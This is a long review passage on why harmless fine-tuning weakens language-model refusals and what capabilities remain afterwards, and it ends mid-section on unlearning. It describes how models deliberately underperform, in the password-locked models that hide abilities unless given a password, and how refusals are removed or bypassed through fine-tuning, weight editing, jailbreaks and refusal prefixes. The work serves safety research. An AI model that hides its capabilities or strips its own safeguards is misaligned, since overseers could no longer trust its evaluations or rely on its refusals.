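*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's refusal signal is distinct from its judgement that a request is harmful. The paper examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's internal state at the last word of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, but a few markers later, at the end of the whole prompt, it mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

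They then added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", even though it made the model refuse the same request without the question. So a model can be made to refuse a request that it still classifies as harmless.

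*HARC* (2026) reports that the separation between the two signals appears in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signals differ most in the late layers, the last stages of processing before the model produces a word.

Refusal may also draw on very little of what a model knows about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies saved throughout training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, but the refusal signal was largely new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest match in the base model. In a test on matched requests, refusal depended mainly on a narrow cue for harm, and about three quarters of what drove it was outside the moral content.

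This would explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep its moral opinions, as many helpful-only models seem to. But the causal test covers only OLMo-3, and a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested instead that refusal draws on broad moral content.

#### Does fine-tuning move the signal?

The refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that this drift is what weakens refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked three models through fine-tuning and found drift in all of them, with the most early in training. The researchers only speculate that it contributes to the loss of safety.

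A representation can drift without damage, because the rest of the model may shift with it. In OLMo-3, safety training turned the representation of moral content by about 40 degrees, and a simple probe could still read it perfectly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore distinguishes several ways refusals could be lost: harmful requests might stop activating the refusal signal, the signal itself might change shape, or learning the new task might require changes that interfere with it. These can produce the same compliance rate, so a refusal test can't show which one occurred.

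### The first few words of a reply

Most refusals start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1% of the 330 prohibited requests from the 2023 fine-tuning study. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little beyond these openings.

Each word fragment in a reply depends on those before it, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

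P(harmful answer) = P(its opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of starting an answer it normally refuses to give, and a 0.9 probability of completing that answer once it has started. The probability of a full answer is then 0.0009, so the model looks very safe. If fine-tuning raises the probability of starting to 0.3, the probability of a full answer rises 300-fold to 0.27, even though the model is no more likely to complete an answer it has started. Refusals on every subject share the same few openings, so fine-tuning that makes those openings less likely would weaken all of them.

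Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base models gave to each successive word of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed far more over the first few words than later on. When the researchers gave the base models the start of a refusal to continue, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can evidently look safe just by starting its replies like a refusal, because text that starts that way rarely goes on to give a harmful answer.

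Safety training changes only the openings of replies for several reasons. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and hardly anyone writes a paragraph of harmful help before declining. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is nothing later in the reply for training to penalise. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers deliberately limit how much safety training can change a model, to keep it useful. Changing only the openings stays well within that limit.

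#### Holding the openings steady

If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing how replies begin, preventing that change should protect them. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat both in the ordinary way and with a restraint that mainly kept the first five word fragments of each reply close to the original model's. The table shows the share of harmful replies to the 330 requests, averaged over three runs.

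| Harmless training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Openings held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The restraint prevented most of the damage. It lowered scores by less than two points on the first two tasks and lowered accuracy on maths by about four points.

This is the clearest support for any of the five explanations, but it comes from one model. Gemma-1.1-7B stayed below 3% with or without the restraint, so there was almost no damage to prevent. Restraining the openings probably also reduces the total change in the weights, and Kim and colleagues found that keeping the weights close to their starting values protects refusals by itself.

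Some other results fit this explanation less well. Llama-2-7b-Chat kept nearly all its refusals after training on 50,000 ORCA examples, which presumably open with an answer rather than an apology, much as Alpaca and Dolly examples do. If any training on direct answers shifted the openings towards compliance, ORCA should have weakened refusals too. Fraser and colleagues' finding about self-written answers is easier to explain, since training a model on its own answers should do little to change how they begin.

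Refusals don't have to depend on the first words of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this dependence as established for current models, but describes a model trained to assess each request before replying. Safety training changed that model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. Many newer models reason before they answer, so the first words of their output may matter less. None of the experiments on openings tested whether this is true when such models are fine-tuned on harmless data.

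### Harmless examples that work against safety

Each training example pushes the model's weights in a direction given by its gradient. An example that teaches a harmless task can also push the weights towards values that make refusals less likely. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) tested this idea on three Llama chat models and one Gemma model, and found that some small sets of harmless examples can weaken safety much more than others.

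Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, later trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 examples of this kind, chosen for an older Llama model. When they retrained all the weights, Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 random examples from the same source, it rose to 1.76. When they trained only a small add-on, the chosen examples led to a slightly lower score than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31). Conflicting examples can therefore have a large effect, but it depends on the type of training.

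If such examples are the main reason that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, a dataset without them should be fairly safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Meta's released version of Llama-3.1-8B and two versions that they had given extra safety training. They trained each version on 100 Alpaca examples, either random or chosen for low conflict by one of two published rankings. The table shows harmful compliance after this training. Before it, the rate was 6.2% for Meta's version and zero for the other two.

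| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random examples | Low conflict, ranking A | Low conflict, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released by Meta | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Conflict seems to make the damage from fine-tuning worse without being necessary for it. Guo and colleagues describe the damage from random and low-conflict examples as comparable, and conclude that conflict can't be the primary cause. That conclusion is reasonable, because compliance rose above 50% in every case. But "comparable" slightly understates the difference, since low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points.

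Kim and colleagues' experiment with random noise supports this, because the noise removed refusals with no gradients involved.

The explanation could still be right, because a ranking made before training describes only an example's effect at the start, and that effect changes as the weights change. An example that looks harmless at first might weaken safety a few steps later.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

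Springer and colleagues built a mathematical theory around this possibility. It starts from the fact that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even though refusals seem to depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. If a harmless task pushed the weights in a random direction, it would almost certainly miss those few. For example, if 1,000 directions out of a billion were sensitive (again, invented numbers), only about a millionth of a random step's squared length would fall along them.

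Their answer involves curvature, which measures how steeply the damage grows as the weights move away from their starting point. For a small move of length *x* in a direction with curvature λ,

damage ≈ ½λ*x*²

A step in a direction with curvature 100 does 100 times as much damage as an equal step in a direction with curvature 1. "Damage" here means how far the model's probabilities for the right replies to safety questions have moved from their original values, not the share of harmful requests the model answers.

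The theory requires three conditions:

- A few directions have high curvature, and movement in any other direction barely affects refusals.
- At the start, the harmless task pushes the weights almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
- As training continues, the path bends towards them.

The last condition is the important one. A driver who sets off parallel to a cliff edge with the wheels slightly turned will eventually go over it, although the car was pointing in a safe direction at first. If the path bends with a steady acceleration *a*, the distance moved in a sensitive direction after training time *t* is

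*x* = ½*at*²

and putting this into the formula for damage gives

damage ≈ ½λ(½*at*²)² = ⅛λ*a*²*t*⁴

So the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the time makes *x* four times as large, and because damage depends on *x* squared, the damage becomes 16 times as large. Damage of 0.01 after 50 steps would become 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.81 after 150, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse. If the task pushed straight towards a sensitive direction from the start, *x* would grow in proportion to training time, and doubling the time would only quadruple the damage.

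#### What the law assumes

The law gives a lower bound on the damage early in training. It doesn't cover long runs, so it doesn't conflict with Vishnubhotla and colleagues' finding that harmfulness fell in later passes. The derivation treats training as a smooth, continuous process. It also assumes that the original model already gives exactly the replies its developer wanted, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition.

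The proof also has a gap. Its approximation leaves an error that can grow with the cube of training time, while the effect the law describes grows with the fourth power. Over the short periods the law covers, the error could therefore be larger than the effect. The proof doesn't show that the error stays small.

#### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues didn't measure damage over time, so they haven't tested the fourth power itself. They didn't measure the bending of the path either, because calculating it takes too much computation for models of this size.

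The researchers found that a few directions account for most of the curvature, as the theory requires. They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the change in a model's weights falls in those high-curvature directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, some ordinary and some harmful or chosen to cause harm. When they retrained all the weights, the score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the ordinary ones. The exception was the set of conflicting Alpaca examples, which did a lot of damage to both models but didn't score clearly higher than the ordinary datasets. When they trained a small add-on instead, the score wasn't clearly related to how harmful a dataset was.

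Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions. This claim leaves open how often those conditions hold, and their results suggest that they sometimes don't. Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after add-on training on either conversation summaries or maths. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after the same kind of training on maths. The theory can't yet predict which of these outcomes will occur.

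### When the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse

Guo and colleagues published the most recent of the five explanations in September 2026. On their account, a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and safety training teaches it to route that representation to a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the representation intact but disrupts the route, mainly in the last layers.

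They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 random Alpaca examples, again using both the released versions and versions they had given extra safety training. The table shows harmful compliance on the list of 330 requests, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Before | After retraining all weights | After training an add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
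| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

The highest figure, 85.7%, comes from a model that the researchers aligned themselves, using only 256 examples. Meta's own version reached 75.4%, which is still a large rise for 100 harmless examples and far more than other studies found for the same model.

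The training was probably unusually harsh. Meta's version also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after the same 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training an add-on left the exam score almost unchanged after 100 examples, and compliance fell in both released models. But after 5,000 examples with the add-on, Llama's compliance reached 44.8%. These results show how fragile refusals can be under heavy retraining, but a customer who fine-tunes more gently should expect much less damage.

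#### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

To find where the damage happens, Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix, a standard way to measure how sensitive a model's outputs are to its weights. They took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For each pair *i*, they calculated a list of numbers *g*ᵢ, which gives the change in the log-probability of the refusal for a small change in each weight. The matrix is the average of these lists multiplied by themselves:

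*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ

For a small step *v* in the weights, *v*ᵀ*Fv* is the average squared change in the log-probability of refusing. Its largest value for a step of length 1 is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. The researchers calculated the sharpness separately for each block of weights.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last one. In a control model trained on science questions and then fine-tuned on the same 100 examples, last-layer sharpness for the right answers rose only 1.2-fold. Sensitivity scales with the square root of sharpness, so a step of the same size in the most sensitive direction now changes the log-probability of a refusal about 3.3 times as much as before, compared with 1.1 times for a science answer.

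Guo and colleagues treat this rise as part of the cause, but it could partly be a result of the lost refusals. The gradient for a refusal is usually larger when the model is less likely to give that refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing for any reason would tend to show greater sharpness on this measure. Accuracy on the science questions fell much less than refusals did, so one would expect a smaller rise there anyway.

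#### Is the recognition of harm still there?

The evidence on this point is better. Guo and colleagues measured at each layer whether the model leaned towards a refusing word or a complying one. In the safety-trained model, the leaning towards refusal grew through the late layers and became the stronger of the two. After harmless fine-tuning, it still grew, but the leaning towards compliance appeared earlier and grew larger.

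They then copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one as it was about to write its first word. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original leaning towards refusal. Only a small calculation separates that state from the choice of word, so copying it would nearly always reproduce the original model's choice. Copying states from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because the fine-tuned model's later layers were apparently processing those states differently.

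Other studies support the idea that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal barely changed in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. That training was deliberately harmful, so harmless training seems even less likely to erase the signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues, although it shows clearly only at certain markers in the text. Some helpful-only models also expressed regret about their harmful answers, which is consistent with recognition surviving.

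#### Recovery from a few examples

If fine-tuning disrupts only the process that triggers refusal, a small amount of safety training should restore it. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general exams stayed about the same in most cases, though one model lost 11 points on a reading test.

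Even without more training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so Guo and colleagues infer that the model still has that information.

The inference from the phrase is weaker than it looks, because base models also stop helping when their replies start with a refusal, and would do so even if they couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The recovery from 10 examples is more persuasive, but Guo and colleagues didn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused almost everything would also score 0%.

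### Where the explanations overlap and fall short

Routing, first words and a shared signal may describe much the same mechanism. Guo and colleagues measured the model's tendency to refuse at the first word of the reply, which is also where safety training changes the probabilities most. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, just before that word. The simplest account combining these findings is that a model detects many kinds of harm separately, these detections feed a partly shared refusal signal, and the signal acts mainly by determining how the reply begins. Damage near the end of this chain would then weaken refusals on many subjects at once and leave most other abilities intact.

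Curvature and conflicting examples are possible explanations for why harmless training would damage the chain in the first place, but the evidence for them is thinner. The noise experiment suggests that almost any sizeable change in the weights can weaken refusals. If so, curvature may not be needed to explain the effect of heavy retraining, though it could still matter for gentle training.

None of the five accounts predicts which refusals will survive. A shared signal explains why losses spread, but not why they spread less after training on cybersecurity than after training on physical safety. The accounts also don't explain Wang, Hu and colleagues' finding that a surface cue in the training requests can keep the change from spreading. An account that explained this would have to cover both what the model learns from the examples and which parts of the model are fragile.

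Nearly all this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, most of which answer without reasoning first. Reblitz-Richardson included one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Its refusals also depended on a cue for harm, but its reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply. Such a model may not settle whether to refuse until well after its first word.

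## When a model stops refusing, is what it says correct and useful?

A model that has stopped refusing may give confident but wrong answers. Most refusal tests wouldn't detect these errors, because their judges don't check replies against known answers. None of the studies of harmless fine-tuning described so far checked whether the dangerous answers were correct.

A model can comply with a harmful request without giving much real help. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of 548 on-topic replies to harmful requests. Counting every on-topic reply as harmful would have overstated the number of harmful replies nearly fivefold.

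A model's score can rise because it stops refusing, even if it has gained no skill. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter coding model that scored 0% for writing valid code because it refused every test request. Removing its refusals raised the score to at least 95% without teaching it anything about programming.

### Testing accuracy with harmless questions

Dangerous answers are hard to check directly. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a researcher who collected working ones would have created a hazard. A fair test also needs a baseline of how well the same model would have answered if it had never refused.

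Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They first measured how many school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions a model got right. Next, they made it refuse the whole subject, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning it on refusals. Then they used eight published types of method to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

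tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the original model's accuracy, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after it has been made to refuse less. *J* excludes questions it still refuses, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers.

Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of the maths problems. When a standing instruction made it refuse, the most damaging method for getting past the refusals left it answering only about 8% correctly, a relative loss of accuracy, or "tax", of 91%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Some other methods barely reduced accuracy. Those that reduced it more tended to change the prompt a lot, for example by having another language model rewrite it. How often a method got past the refusals was a poor predictor of how accurate the answers would be.

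Fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions and answers removed the refusals and, unlike some other methods, largely preserved its accuracy on both subjects. This result is the most relevant to harmless fine-tuning, which also lets the user ask a plain question. But the training data covered the same subject the model had been taught to refuse, which may have helped it stay accurate. The refusals were also new and artificial. The result shows that a model can lose its refusals without losing much accuracy, but not that training on unrelated data would have the same effect.

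Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had built into a model. They reworded maths problems to involve crimes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to involve unicorns and magic potions. Getting past the refusals lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with the control. In one case, a model correctly worked out that a worker would earn 20 kilograms more cargo than a colleague. When the story was about smuggling, it answered 7, with a detailed explanation that could easily have convinced someone who didn't already know the answer.

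#### Asking for a letter instead of an explanation

Another approach uses questions that are close to the dangerous subject but safe to publish. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on these questions with and without the answer options. The models refused some questions when they had to answer in their own words, but almost none when they only had to choose a letter. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not they usually refused the open-ended version.

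This is good evidence that the models have the knowledge they refuse to give, and it goes further than Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes because these questions have right answers. It doesn't prove that the models could give useful help. A model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and recognising the right answer is much easier than producing it without seeing the options. Even a perfect score on isolated facts wouldn't show that a model could combine them into a working plan.

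### Which abilities survive

How much a model can still do depends on how it lost its refusals. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared two ways of removing refusals from six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of which reason before answering. One was fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, and the other was editing the weights directly, without training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

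| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | After direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Follows precise instructions | 79.9% | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| Summaries with factual errors | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |

The fine-tuned and edited versions would both look dangerous in a refusal test, but the fine-tuned one got facts wrong in nearly every summary. Fine-tuning harmed Llama-3.1-8B the most. Averaged over the six models, fine-tuning reduced general ability by 13.4%, while editing reduced it by 2.2%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of summaries with errors by 41 percentage points, while editing lowered it slightly.

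The damage extended to harmful tasks. When Halloran asked the models to help with cyberattacks, three of the six gave useful help less often after fine-tuning than before. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B went from 80.5% to 60.1%, although it had also become much less likely to refuse on a separate list of harmful requests. Editing increased the rate in all six models, though usually by only a few points. As Halloran puts it, lower refusal rates are "necessary but not sufficient" for harmful capability. (Even "necessary" is a little strong, since the original models already helped with most of the cyberattack requests.)

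Whether harmless fine-tuning does similar damage depends on how heavy the training is. Guo and colleagues' Llama model did much worse on MMLU after heavy retraining on harmless examples, but not after they trained a small add-on on the same data. A customer who fine-tunes lightly will probably have a model that knows about as much as it did before. Halloran's averages are a poor estimate of what ordinary customer data would do, because his data also contained harmful examples.

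*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) also found that equally compliant models can differ a lot. Kabir and Tiganj removed refusals from two small models in three ways, all of which brought harmfulness scores close to the maximum. On an easy science exam, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.9% to 42.4% with one method but stayed within about four points of its original score with the other two. After one of those other two methods, though, the models said they had carried out actions they had no means of performing, and made up facts about things that don't exist. Further training reduced this without bringing the refusals back. A strong tendency to comply can apparently stop a model from checking whether it can do what was asked.

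*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reported that four families of open models kept most of their general and hazardous knowledge after their refusals were removed. But Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, found that publicly shared versions of two open models, advertised as refusing less, did not consistently outperform the originals on security tasks.

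### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

These studies mostly ask what a model loses along with its refusals. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked how much a capable attacker could gain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a budget of millions of dollars for computing. They modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in two different ways:

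- They trained it to stop refusing. Its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests.
- They also trained it in the dangerous fields themselves, biology and cybersecurity, and gave it tools such as a web browser.

The second kind of training can add ability as well as expose ability the model already had, so its results are weak evidence about harmless data unless one can separate the two effects.

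#### Biology

The researchers used four tests of their own, some of them built by experts. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online. They then introduced mistakes into the procedures and asked what would go wrong. Twelve other experts answered a sample of the questions to provide a human baseline. The procedures were harmless, but the questions tested the kind of practical judgement that a harmful project would require.

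The released model refused often on only one of the four tests, which asked for long written answers about biological threats. The researchers graded these answers with detailed marking schemes. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused. After the full training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Because the first score reflects refusals, the increase doesn't measure how much knowledge the model gained.

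On the other tests, removing refusals couldn't make much difference because the model rarely refused. The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training for that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the browser.

#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests separate willingness from specialist knowledge more cleanly, because the original model never refused them and so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on hacking puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. On harder exercises, where a model has to work through a simulated network, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that neither willingness nor specialist knowledge would have fixed,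 such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early.

#### Comparison with other models

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It did not beat o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. On four further biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing.

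The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but usually only slightly. It was level with Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on another. On the long written answers, its lead over those two and Qwen3 Thinking was within the margin of error. It clearly beat all three only on the expert-written laboratory problems, where the unmodified gpt-oss also clearly beat them. The other open models had neither the special training nor the same tools. They would have scored higher with both, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

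OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model didn't reach "High" in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it used the results in deciding to release it. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR (2025), looked at the method, but METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing it was a good idea. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, and that restoring the dangerous documents filtered out of the pretraining text might have raised the scores further.

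### Exposing an ability and adding one

The gpt-oss study shows why the contents of the training data matter. Fine-tuning can expose an existing ability by making a model willing to use it, or it can add a new one.

Harmless data on unrelated subjects can do the first but has no obvious way of doing the second. Let *c* be the share of dangerous requests that a model answers after such training, and let *a* be the accuracy it would have had before training if it had answered all of them. If the training adds no relevant ability, then

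usable dangerous answers ≤ *a*

because *c* can't exceed 1 and accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Training on the dangerous subject has no such ceiling.

Developers can already estimate *a*, and therefore the worst that unrelated fine-tuning could expose, by testing a helpful-only model well. The estimate will be too low if the testers prompt the model poorly, give it too little time to reason, or use a version whose training damaged it.

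Harmless data can still be related to a dangerous subject, so fine-tuning on it may add to what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for general science or ordinary cybersecurity could improve dangerous abilities as a by-product. A company that fine-tunes a model on legitimate virology is adding relevant knowledge even if every example is innocent. Practice at reasoning or using tools might also help a model make better use of what it already knows.

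A model can also use information from outside its weights, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that search tools make this a wider problem, because a model that never learned a subject could look up the information and pass it on. Removing refusals from such a model could therefore matter even though its weights don't hold the answer. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model that knows the subject may well search better too. According to the paper, there was no known direct test of this in large models.

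### How much stronger models raise the stakes

A model's refusals provide less protection when it knows less. In 2025, there was some reason to think that models' inaccuracy itself provided a fair amount of protection. A laboratory trial that year found that access to language models didn't give novices the expected boost. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle, and that newer models gave more accurate advice in 2026.

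In April 2026, pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above every human expert on SecureBio's fixed tests of biology knowledge. Their results were also strong, but less conclusive, on tasks that required acting over many steps. This is a large change from gpt-oss, which fell short of experts on some biology tests even after training designed to make it dangerous.

Getting past refusals also reduces accuracy less than it used to. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but this no longer holds for the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreak methods on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on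 questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall.

Many of those methods disguised the question, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decipher it. Fine-tuning that removes refusals avoids this problem because users can then ask in plain words. The drop in answer quality measured with disguised prompts therefore probably overstates what a fine-tuned model would lose, unless the training itself damaged the model. It would be unwise to rely on a strong model giving poor answers once it has lost its refusals.

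Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can supervise what happens to them after release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that an open-weight model published in November 2026 did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks. Just over a year earlier, every model in OpenAI's study, including o3, had failed its network exercises without hints. The exercises were different, so the scores aren't comparable, but a lack of general competence is a much weaker safeguard than it was.

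A lost refusal can expose more in a more capable model, though greater capability doesn't make harmless fine-tuning more likely to remove refusals. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that starts answering questions about weapons may mostly produce plausible mistakes, while a strong model from late 2026 could answer correctly. Nobody has yet published a study that fine-tunes such a strong model on harmless data and then has experts check its dangerous answers, so any estimate of this risk is still an inference.

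## Can unrelated training bring back knowledge that was hidden, removed or never learned?

Fine-tuning can often bring back knowledge that a model hides or that developers tried to remove, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain that knowledge. Such data can't supply facts the model never learned, though a capable model may infer some of them. This matters to developers who doubt that refusals will last and want to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself or keep the model from learning it.

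### Abilities hidden behind a password

To study hidden knowledge, researchers need a model that certainly has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned it on good answers, without the password, to see how much of its ability came back.

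The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU exam questions. For tasks that need long answers, training on one good example often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Explanations of mistakes also improved quickly, but never became as good as they were with the password.

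Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether 512 examples from one field would restore performance in others. In maths, examples from a single branch or difficulty level worked as well as examples from all of them. Recovery also carried over between maths and programming. On MMLU, recovery depended on which subject the examples came from. Recovery carried over even when each field had its own password, although some of those models hid their abilities less well to begin with.

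One explanation is that the models had learned a general tendency to answer badly, and the good examples removed it everywhere. Similarly, a general tendency to refuse would explain Mushtaq and colleagues' results.

But the examples were closely related to the hidden knowledge. They were correct answers to the kinds of question the models had been trained to get wrong, so they directly opposed that training. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried examples from a field they had left out of the locking, and found that the locking had spread there anyway. They call training on such a field "not very effective" in the text, but describe it as about as efficient as usual in the caption to the same results, so it's hard to say how well it worked.

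Fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks. Answers that bad are unlikely to have taught the models much, so training alone probably undid some of the hiding. The gain was small compared with the effect of good examples.

Hiding may be harder to undo if a model learns it from the start. In a toy task, tiny models that had hidden an ability since the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that had learned to hide it later. All of them eventually recovered it. Real hidden knowledge could be harder to reach, because the locked models had practised the hidden skills with the password, and a fact that a model met twice in pretraining may not return so easily. However, O'Brien and colleagues list several other studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which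 fine-tuning on a few examples brought out abilities that a model wasn't showing.

### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge altogether. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject. The other, NPO, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely.

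The researchers then fine-tuned each version on 10 general biology examples that contained none of the tested knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 64.4%.

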